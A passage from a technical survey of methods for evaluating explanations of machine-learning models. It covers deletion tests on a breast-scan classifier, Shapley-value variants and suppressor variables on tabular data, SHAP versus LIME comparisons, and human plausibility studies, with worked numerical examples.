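When patches are blacked out, the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358 and random order scores 0.355, so the test barely distinguishes the methods from each other or from random order. All these scores are close to one third, the average confidence of a three-class model that gives the same output for every scan. The first black patches probably destroyed the prediction, regardless of which patches they were. With attention masking, the two best methods score 0.336, against 0.512 for random order. HiResCAM, which was slightly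 worse than random order with black patches, is clearly better than random order with attention masking.

It is less clear which of the top two methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, is better. They tie on deletion with attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout does better over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM does better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), but the 95% intervals overlap in both cases. Intervals for the per-scan difference between the methods would have been a more sensitive test than separate intervals for each method.

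A class-specific method has an advantage in this test, because it knows which class's confidence the test will track. To compare the two kinds more fairly, the study also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes:

| Method | Class-specific deletion | Class-agnostic deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
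| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer Attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM falls from joint first to last, and the gradient methods lose nearly all their lead over plain attention. The study concludes that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. The results for the two leading methods fit that conclusion, but the other three methods hardly changed. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients where the originals keep only positive values, so some of Grad-CAM's drop may come from mixing evidence for and against a class. GMAR's class-specific score is 0.412 in the first comparison and 0.445 in the second. Both comparisons use attention masking, so one of the scores is presumably wrong.

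The study covers one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The study rightly argues that an explanation should be as faithful to a weak model as to a strong one, but this doesn't show that the same methods would rank highest on a better classifier. The result about black masking is better supported, because it matches what Jain and colleagues found on ordinary photographs.

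### How far the tests agree

*DocXEval* (2026) measured how well faithfulness metrics agree by correlating their rankings across datasets, models and settings. The models interpret document pages using both images and text, so the figures may not apply exactly to photographs. Five metrics, including faithfulness correlation and sufficiency, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, one of which checks whether the model's output changes steadily, did not correlate with any of the others. Those two had also failed to separate the methods statistically, which suggests that they are poor measures rather than measures of a different property.

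Different kinds of test agree less. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues includes both the pointing game and Faithfulness Estimate, which measures how well the attributions correlate with drops in the model's score. When the eleven methods that work on every network are ranked by each test, the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.3 on ResNet-50 and about −0.5 on MaxViT, a transformer. On MaxViT, the plain gradient ranks first by Faithfulness Estimate and tenth by the pointing game.

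Faithfulness correlation was near zero for every method in that benchmark, from −0.072 to 0.085, and Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the standard form of the metric does not distinguish between methods. The settings they used explain much of this result. Each trial replaced 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each correlation used only 20 trials. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost the same as the spread they found between images. Their significance test also checks for a consistent ranking of methods across the eight networks, so it could miss a real difference on a single network. A larger patch and more trials might give a different result.

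When tests disagree, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) recommends stating which property takes priority for the intended use, and why. For a developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts, a planted-shortcut test and a deletion result that beats its controls should count for more than how well the explanation overlaps with the object.

### What carries over to another model

Rankings of methods carry over poorly. Nishankar and colleagues correlated the pointing-game rankings of every pair of networks and found an average of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. These are some of the scores, where a random pixel gets 0.61:

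| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Three of these networks are transformers, and Grad-CAM is excellent on two of them and worse than random on the third, EfficientViT. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information from the whole image to every position. Nishankar and colleagues measured much flatter features in its last layer than in Swin's, and Grad-CAM depends on that layer to show where things are. Grad-CAM++, a variant with more complex weights, divides by a quantity that can approach zero when every patch attends to every other, which would explain its poor result on ViT-B/16. The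 networks also differ in size, so architecture may not account for all of the differences in results.

Removal tests show the same dependence on the model. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the breast scans, but none of the three Grad-CAM variants that Kuturin and colleagues tried had a clear advantage over random regions on their detector. The same study compared two detectors. None of the maps beat the random one on the earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, but twelve of seventeen did on the later detector. The methods had not changed, but a deletion test cannot compare maps when the model's output hardly changes.

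A few differences between methods held across all eight networks in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. SmoothGrad ranked significantly above the plain gradient and gradient times input in the pointing game, and RISE was significantly more stable than LIME. With only eight networks, the benchmark could detect only large differences, so there may be other consistent ones. Results about the tests themselves generalize better. Black patches can hide the difference between a real explanation and a random one on both photographs and breast scans, and when the target boxes are large and central, any map that peaks near the middle scores well, whatever the network. A published ranking is a reasonable way to choose which methods to try, but choosing between them requires running the tests, with their controls, on the model that needs explaining.

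## Comparing explanations of models for tabular data

A table usually has far fewer features than a photograph, and each one has a name. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 32 datasets with an average of 93 columns and a minimum of four. Unlike pixels, columns have no spatial layout, so nobody can draw a box around the relevant ones. Pereira and colleagues leave out overlap measures for this reason. An expert could list the columns that ought to matter, but agreement with that list would measure only an explanation's plausibility.

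Columns also come in different units, which can reverse a ranking by Robustness-S. Dividing each numeric column by its standard deviation gives a common scale, but this does not work for categories. Many models receive a category as one-hot columns, one per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest. Changing "nurse" to any other job then changes two columns by 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the standard deviation of age is 14 years, a change of job counts about as much as a 20-year difference in age. If the jobs are numbered instead, the distance between two jobs depends on their order in the list.

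Categorical features such as occupation also have no small steps between values. Stability tests add a little noise to the input, between 0.01 and 0.05 in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues. In a one-hot column for nurses, this could change a 1 to 1.05, which doesn't correspond to any occupation. The change doesn't affect the output of a decision tree that splits the column at 0.5, but it does affect the output of a logistic regression, so the test treats the two models differently for no good reason. An evaluator has to either keep categories fixed or switch whole categories and state how large a change each switch counts as.

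### Two versions of the Shapley value

Columns in a table are often strongly correlated, and Shapley values then depend on how the calculation fills in the absent columns. If T is the set of columns present, the two common choices are:

interventional: v(T) = average of f(x_T, other columns drawn from the whole dataset)

conditional: v(T) = average of f over rows whose columns in T match x_T

Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for applicants who own a home and 0 for everyone else, and ignores whether they have contents insurance. Half of the applicants own a home, half have insurance, and the two answers match for 90% of them. For a homeowner with insurance, the calculation is:

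| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only home known | 1 | 1 |
| Only insurance known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of home** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of insurance** | 0 | 0.2 |

The conditional version gives insurance 0.2 because people with insurance are more likely to own a home, even though the model never uses the insurance column. For a homeowner without insurance, it gives −0.2 to insurance and 0.7 to home ownership.

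*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead. Interventional values can create impossible combinations of feature values, as can any method that samples replacements from the whole dataset. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots two correlated columns and shows that some of these combinations fall well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate.

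In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" because a column the model ignores always gets zero, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they share credit among columns that carry the same information. In one example, a linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index is not an input, but it gets a clearly non-zero conditional value because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive column that its developers left out, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could do so too.

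They then compared the two versions on two tasks. The first used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted risk, which fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because the interventional value in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the column's weight and μᵢ its average. The output falls by exactly that amount when the column is set to its average.

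The second task used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response computed from 40 of those genes plus noise. Chen and colleagues trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. This is better evidence because the experimenters knew in advance which genes affected the response, but it concerns which genes matter in the data rather than which ones the model used.

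The conditional version is therefore a poor choice for a credit-refusal notice, which must name factors the lender scored. It is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating how every set of columns depends on every other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on tables for this estimation and describes the conditional version as standard. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the usual software for tree models, default to the interventional version. The term "SHAP values" can refer to either version, so a report that doesn't specify which is ambiguous.

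### A column that only removes noise

In the lender example, the model ignored the disputed column. A suppressor variable is harder to judge, because the model needs it even though it is unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a model may use age to correct the reading.

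In a simple version, the disease signal is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the age effect is +1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. Column 1, blood pressure, is the signal plus the age effect. Column 2 is the age effect alone. The model subtracts column 2 from column 1 and recovers the signal exactly. With equal numbers of each kind of patient, the Shapley values are:

| Patient | Blood pressure | Age | Output | Interventional (pressure, age) | Conditional (pressure, age) |
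|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ill | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Younger, ill | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Older, healthy | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Younger, healthy | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

Age alone does not help predict the disease, and blood pressure alone is enough to determine who has it only in the first and last rows. For the younger ill patient, interventional values attribute the prediction entirely to age and not at all to blood pressure. A doctor could easily take this to mean that being young is a sign of the disease.

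In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked through a version with normally distributed noise and showed that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all credit the suppressor. Its weight can be more than twice that of the informative column, so keeping only the top-ranked column does not help. Removal tests do not expose the problem either. If a test replaces age with its average in the table above, the output becomes 0 for two of the four patients, so explanations that credit age score well.

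Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each column by its covariance with the model's output, which here is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. But Pattern gives one score per column for the whole dataset, so it doesn't explain the prediction for a particular patient.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that a column should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people rely on this association when they use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge or to look for new scientific findings. They also point out that a hiring model might put weight on a protected characteristic to remove its influence from another column, and a high score for that characteristic would then look like evidence of discrimination.

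Those who want explanations to be true to the model conclude the opposite. One of the common axioms Sarpong and Commey list is that a feature must get a non-zero score if it changes the prediction, as age does. If a clerk records the younger ill patient as older, the output goes from 1 to −1 and the model misses the disease. An explanation that gave age a score of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a column in such cases. If the patient really were older, their blood pressure would be higher too, and the output would stay at 1.

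*cc-Shapley* (2026) traces suppressors to blood pressure having two causes, so age becomes informative about the disease once the reading is known. It also warns against judging each column alone, because columns can be informative in combination. Suppose the label is whether two yes-or-no columns match. Neither column alone is associated with the label, so the rule proposed by Haufe and colleagues would forbid crediting either, although together they determine the label.

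An evaluator has to decide which question an explanation should answer before calling it wrong. An explanation of what the model does should give age credit, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that age predicts the disease. If the question is instead which measurements are related to the disease, age should get zero, and most attribution methods are the wrong tool. It is hard to say how often suppressors matter in practice, and according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), this is likely to differ considerably between applications.

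### Why SHAP and LIME disagree

SHAP and LIME can disagree even on a linear model with independent columns, where both are exact. Suppose a risk score rises by 2 for each standard deviation of debt. For an applicant with average debt, SHAP gives debt a score of 0, because average debt does not move the prediction away from the average. When LIME fits a slope, it gives debt a score of 2, because one more standard deviation of debt would raise the risk score by 2. For an applicant whose debt is two standard deviations below average, SHAP gives −4 and LIME still gives 2.

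By default, LIME's standard software for tables sorts each numeric column into quartiles and scores membership of a quartile instead of the slope. Two people who say they used LIME may therefore have computed different quantities.

Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of column subsets) and feature ablation, which is leave-one-out with the column average as its reference value. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, another tree-based model, on each dataset. They used five metrics:

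- Faithfulness Estimate correlates the scores with the changes in output when columns are altered (high is good).
- Selectivity removes columns in order of score, like a deletion curve (low is good).
- Average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity measure explanation stability (low means stable).
- Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads its credit over the columns (low means a few columns get most of it).

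They sorted the results into ten groups by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. These are the ranges of the group averages for rows that all three models classified correctly:

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
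| Average sensitivity | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

Feature ablation scores highest on Faithfulness Estimate largely because the method and the metric both alter columns and measure the change in output, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. The three methods score nearly the same on Selectivity, which tests only the order of the columns.

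The settings may explain much of the remaining difference. Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, even though one dataset had 1,776 columns, so part of its instability is probably sampling error. LIME used only a very narrow neighbourhood of each row. A tree model's output stays the same until a column crosses a threshold, so there may often have been no change in output for LIME to explain, and an explanation with little content can easily be stable. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that the width of the neighbourhood accounts for LIME's low faithfulness.

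Better predictions did not reliably come with better explanations. Explanations tended to be less stable and more spread out in the groups with higher F1 scores. But those groups contained different datasets, often with more columns, and complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of columns, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of the data. A cleaner comparison is between rows that all three models got wrong and rows predicted correctly. Selectivity hardly differed between the two, while LIME's faithfulness was lower on the wrong rows in eight of the ten groups. A good score on these metrics therefore does not indicate that the prediction is right.

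Other studies disagree about LIME's stability. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both LIME and SHAP so unstable on two financial datasets that it left them out of its main analysis. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on artificial data with known answers and found that correlation between columns affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method. LIME got worse as the number of columns grew. A general ranking of SHAP and LIME is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the number of columns, their correlations and the sampling settings.

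### Planting the answer in a table

Artificial tables make it possible to score explanations directly. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three tasks, each with 20 columns, of which five or six determined the label and the rest were noise. The label depended on weighted sums in the linear task, on curved functions such as sines and squares in the sparse task, and on products of columns in the interaction task. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods, including one that the paper introduces.

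The new method, AGOP-IxG, starts from the gradient times the column's distance from its average. Before multiplying, it filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the model's score varied most across the training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the planted answer (high is good) and the share of credit that went to noise columns (low is good):

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
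|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 7% | 0.516, 24% | 0.534, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.642, 16% | 0.511, 41% | 0.466, 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559, 25% | 0.403, 45% | 0.432, 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.521, 30% | 0.400, 46% | 0.431, 54% |
| LIME | 0.696, 17% | 0.358, 62% | 0.230, 63% |

LIME nearly matches the best method on the linear task, which suits its linear approximation. On the other two tasks, it does little better than dividing attribution equally among all columns, which would put 75% and 70% of it on the noise columns. AGOP-IxG also took less than a tenth of a second per dataset, while SHAP took about 33 seconds.

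AGOP-IxG's advantage in these results may have little to do with faithfulness. The planted answer comes from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 85% on new data, so it had memorised labels that noise had flipped. It may well have used the noise columns to do so. If so, some of the credit SHAP gives those columns is correct, and filtering it out makes the explanation match the formula more closely but the network less. The planted answer also has the same form as AGOP-IxG, a gradient times a distance from the average.

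Katakam used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit-card default. ROAR provides little information about single predictions. The five methods scored within 0.01 of each other on both datasets. AGOP-IxG ranked last on the income data and third on the credit data.

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues avoid the gap between formula and model by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one known behaviour. In the "interacting" network, a category decides how much a number counts. In the "conflicting" network, a category cancels a number, as when a normal temperature means little because the patient has taken a drug against fever. These are the mean squared errors of four methods (low is good):

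| Method | Weighted sum | Interacting | Conflicting | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, but Kernel SHAP's error is 35 times larger on logical AND. The difference likely comes from how each method samples, not from the definition of the Shapley value. A poor result for "SHAP" may therefore apply only to one program with one setting.

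Even here, the correct answer depends on a choice, because Lee and colleagues derived it by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. How to divide credit between a number and the category that controls it is a matter of convention, so integrated gradients' perfect score on the interacting network shows that the method divides credit as they did. The tests give clearer evidence of software errors. One network has columns that cannot affect the predicted probabilities, yet DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, gave those columns large scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that a popular library applied in the wrong case. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.

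### When the explanation changes and the class does not

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how much explanations depend on a choice made when preparing the data: whether to record age in years or in bands. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then left the model unchanged and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. With three bands of equal width, for example, every age under 41.3 became 29.2. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

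Both Kernel SHAP and LIME use random sampling, so their scores change even when nothing else does. Patel measured this by repeating each explanation with different random seeds, three times for Kernel SHAP and five for LIME. A change in the score for age counted as "large" if it exceeded 95% of the changes that came from the seed alone:

| Age bands | Median change in SHAP score for age | People whose class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
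|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 0.0062 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 0.0036 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 0.0009 | 0.8% | 45% |

So between 45% and 94% of people had a change in the SHAP score for age that was large relative to the random noise, while their predicted class stayed the same. The scores are in units of probability, and with ten bands the typical change was only about a tenth of a percentage point. With three equal bands it was about two percentage points, enough to matter to someone comparing age with another column with a similar score.

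The order of the columns within each explanation barely changed. The median rank correlation with the original explanation was at least 0.979, and the top three columns typically stayed the same. A reader who wants a shortlist of columns would notice almost no difference, but one who compares the sizes of the scores might notice one.

The change does not mean that SHAP was wrong either, because the model received a different input. Patel proves that using age bands with a fixed model gives the same Kernel SHAP scores as changing the ages of both the person being explained and the people they are compared with, then explaining the original model. LIME's score for age changed by more than its random noise in only two of the six conditions, but that noise was about five times as large as SHAP's on the same scale, so it may have hidden the effect. The study covers one dataset, one column and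 one model, so the percentages may not hold for other tables.

### A procedure for a credit or medical table

1. Decide whether the explanation is about the model or about the data. Use interventional Shapley values for a refusal or a disputed diagnosis, where the issue is what the model did. Use conditional values to look for related measurements, and don't present them as columns the model used.

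2. Prepare the columns before computing any scores. Divide numeric columns by their standard deviation for LIME and for any test that measures distance. Treat each category as one column and switch whole categories, since LIME can otherwise invent a person with two occupations or none. Drop exact duplicates, as Patel did with a column that recorded education a second time as a number. For Kernel SHAP, fill absent columns from real rows, because an average of category codes may correspond to no category at all.

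3. Group columns that are strongly correlated or that correct one another, such as waist size and body mass index, or blood pressure and age. Choose the groups from the data and from knowledge of the field, before seeing the scores. A group then enters or leaves the calculation as a whole. In the lender example, home and insurance together get 0.5 under both versions of the Shapley value, and in the disease example the pair gets the full output for every patient. The versions agree in general when the groups are independent of each other. Grouping can hide a protected characteristic, so score that column separately as well.

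4. Run each explanation at least five times with different seeds. If the gap between two columns is no larger than the variation between runs, report them as tied or increase the number of samples. For claims about a method in general, retrain the model several times too. Repeated runs measure only sampling noise, so for conditional values they miss errors in the estimated relationships between columns.

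5. Test the methods on a planted answer that resembles the real table. Keep the real columns, as Chen and colleagues did with the genes, and generate new labels from a known rule. Include a column that duplicates another and one that only removes noise. Then apply the rule itself as the model, so that the correct answer describes what the methods are explaining, and repeat the test with a trained model.

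6. Run a removal test on the real model with the same safeguards as for images: a random ranking, and a reference value that the attribution method does not use.

7. Report the version of the Shapley value, the rows used to fill absent columns, the groups, the number of samples and seeds, and whether LIME sorted numeric columns into quartiles. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for such assumptions. Give the scores with their variation between runs, and record how the columns were prepared, including any bands. If someone later changes the preparation, compute the explanations again even if the model's accuracy has stayed the same.

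## Asking people whether an explanation looks right

Most of the tests described so far run the model on altered inputs or on data with a known answer. Researchers also often measure plausibility, by asking people instead of running the model. They show people an explanation and record their opinion of it, or compare the explanation with the features people would have picked themselves.

### How researchers collect these judgements

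In a rating study, volunteers see an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and rate the explanation, usually from 1 to 5. In a preference study, they see several explanations and choose one. In a marking study, they mark the words or regions they consider relevant without seeing any explanation, and a program measures how well each explanation agrees with the marks. The boxes and outlines used to score image heat maps are marks of this kind.

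Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and 58% of them evaluated it quantitatively. Plausibility, which the review calls coherence, was one of the two properties those papers tested most often. Only 22% of the 312 papers included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited experts in the field.

Some researchers take care over which judgements they rely on. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) correlates an explanation's scores with the scores people give to the same text patterns. It uses only predictions with a probability above 0.9 and only tasks that people do well (spam filtering and judging the sentiment of clothing reviews), leaving out a task on which people were right only about 55% of the time. These precautions exclude people who don't know the answer and models that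 are unsure of theirs, but not a model that is confident for a reason nobody would guess, such as the husky classifier that relied on snow.

### Thirty users and thirty texts

Hsieh and colleagues ran a study to support Greedy-AS, their method of choosing features by worst-case changes. They recruited 30 people with a background in computer science and used 30 texts from Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic. Each person saw some of the texts with their correct topics and marked the five to seven words most relevant to the topic. Ten people marked each text, and the words they marked most often became the answer key.

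The measure is precision at k, the share of a method's top k words that are in the answer key. The last column is the mean average precision, which here works out as the average of the precisions for k = 1 to 5:

| Method | Top word | Top 3 | Top 5 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Expected gradients | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
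| CFX | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SHAP | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Anchors | 0.93 | – | – | – |

Greedy-AS leads overall by 0.03, but Hsieh and colleagues used only 30 texts and report no uncertainty intervals. Anchors and expected gradients do better on the top word alone. The gap between 0.90 and 0.83 is a difference of two texts.

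Hsieh and colleagues call the result extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the features responsible for the model's prediction, provided that users can pick out the words responsible for it. Users had no way to do that in the study, because they saw the texts and the correct topics but not the classifier or its predictions.

The classifier labels 71% of test texts correctly, so it would get about nine wrong in a random sample of 30. For those texts, the attribution might explain, for example, why the classifier chose "health" when the users had marked words for "sport". Hsieh and colleagues don't say whether they left such texts out.

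The condition is also doubtful when the prediction is right. The users' marks, like boxes drawn around objects, would be the same for any classifier. If a classifier relied on how people phrase their questions, a perfect explanation of it would therefore score badly. Wang and Wang argue more generally that prior knowledge independent of the model cannot be used to test whether an explanation describes the model.

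The comparison also lacks a method that uses information about the topic but ignores the classifier. Random words include "the" and "of", so a score of 0.25 is easy to beat. A program that listed the words most typical of the correct topic in the training data might well beat several of the methods in the table.

Still, seven methods that work in different ways all scored more than twice as high as random. The most likely reason for the agreement is that the classifier often does rely on topical words. If so, a method that finds more of them is probably more faithful, and the ranking is some evidence of faithfulness. But the study did not test whether the classifier relies on these words.

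### When looking right is evidence

A plausible explanation is evidence of faithfulness when faithful explanations look plausible more often than unfaithful ones. The size of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(plausible, given faithful) / P(plausible, given unfaithful)

Above 1, looking right counts in favour of faithfulness. Below 1 it counts against, and at exactly 1 it counts for nothing.

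Take some made-up numbers for heat maps of an animal classifier. Unfaithful maps look plausible 50% of the time, whatever the classifier does. Faithful maps look plausible 90% of the time if the classifier uses the animal, but only 10% of the time if it uses the background. A reviewer who starts out thinking that a map has an even chance of being faithful, and then finds it plausible, should update as follows:

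| | Classifier uses the animal | Classifier uses the background | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful maps that look plausible | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Unfaithful maps that look plausible | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance that a plausible map is faithful | 64% | 17% | 50% |

If q is the probability that the classifier uses the animal, the ratio is 0.2 + 1.6q. At q = 0.75 the ratio is 1.4, which raises the chance of faithfulness from 50% to only 58%. Rating more photographs does not help much, because the doubt about the classifier is the same for every photograph. Ten thousand ratings could measure precisely how plausible the maps look without changing q.

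The reviewer does learn something in the last column, though it concerns the classifier. There are four possibilities, each with a 25% chance at the start:

| | Before | After a plausible map | After an implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map, classifier uses the animal | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Faithful map, classifier uses the background | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Unfaithful map, classifier uses the animal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
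| Unfaithful map, classifier uses the background | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The chance that the classifier uses the animal is 70% after a plausible map and 30% after an implausible one. The chance that the map is faithful stays at 50% either way. If earlier tests had already made the reviewer 90% sure that the map was faithful, a plausible map would raise the chance that the classifier uses the animal to 86%. Judging plausibility is therefore much more useful after a test of faithfulness than in place of one.

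The 50% for unfaithful maps is also an assumption, and it is probably too low. A method that traces outlines or favours the centre of the picture will look plausible more often than that, as Kuturin and colleagues' edge map did in the pointing game. If 90% of unfaithful maps looked plausible, the likelihood ratio would be 1 even for a classifier known to use the animal. Researchers who discard methods because their maps look wrong raise the share of unfaithful maps that look plausible, since the unfaithful methods they keep are the ones that look right.

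*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concepts to explain the behaviour of CLIP, ResNet and VGG, and checks whether each concept is relevant to that behaviour. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a significant share of explanations mixed relevant and spurious concepts. CLIP generally had the highest share of plausible explanations and VGG the lowest.

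The paper presents these results as facts about the models, which rely partly on context that is not essential. That reading requires explanations already known to be faithful. Hsieh and colleagues instead treated plausibility as a fact about the explanation method, which requires a model already known to make its predictions for sensible reasons.

### Why ask people at all

The argument for human judgement is that explanations are meant for people to understand. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". An exact list of the contributions of 150,528 pixel values could pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to a doctor who has five minutes to read it. Deletion curves cannot detect this problem because they don't involve people. Nauta and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's view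 that automated measures work best for kinds of explanation that people have already shown they can understand.

Experts can also recognise problems that tests miss. A removal test might establish that an X-ray classifier depends on a patch in the corner of the image, but it takes someone who reads X-rays to notice that the patch contains a hospital's printed label and no anatomy. The students who looked at explanations of the husky classifier noticed the snow in the same way. An explanation that looks wrong to an expert is worth investigating, even before anyone knows whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

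Sometimes there is also good independent evidence about the model. If a classifier keeps recognising huskies on grass, on sand and indoors, it very probably uses the dog. An implausible map is then fairly strong evidence against the method, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 in the example above. If the method started with a 50% chance of being faithful, an implausible map would lower that to 17%, while a plausible map would raise it only to 64%. A quick look is therefore an easy way to reject bad methods here, but a poor way to choose among the rest.

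I find these arguments convincing as reasons to involve people, but they support asking about comprehension more than about plausibility.

A heat map that sharply outlines the snow is easy to understand, but snow is a poor reason for classifying an image as a wolf. Dembinsky and colleagues list plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people understand explanations and makes them more willing to accept them. Greater acceptance is a benefit only if the explanation deserves to be accepted. Nauta and colleagues also report the objection that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect over methods that may be more faithful to the network.

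### A model of human taste

The largest collection of such judgements is PASTA, from *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, AAAI 2026). It uses 1,000 images, 20 explanation methods and several image classifiers. Some methods produce heat maps and others list concepts. Annotators rated 21 explanations per image, and each explanation got five ratings on each of six questions, for a total of about 633,000 ratings.

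The questions separate qualities that other studies combine. The first measures plausibility, which is whether the explanation matches how the annotator would explain the predicted class. The others ask whether the annotator would trust the explanation, whether it is easy to understand, whether people of different backgrounds and cultures could understand it, and how much it changes when the image changes slightly or strongly. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that a map that highlights a dog to explain the prediction "cat" can be clear but implausible.

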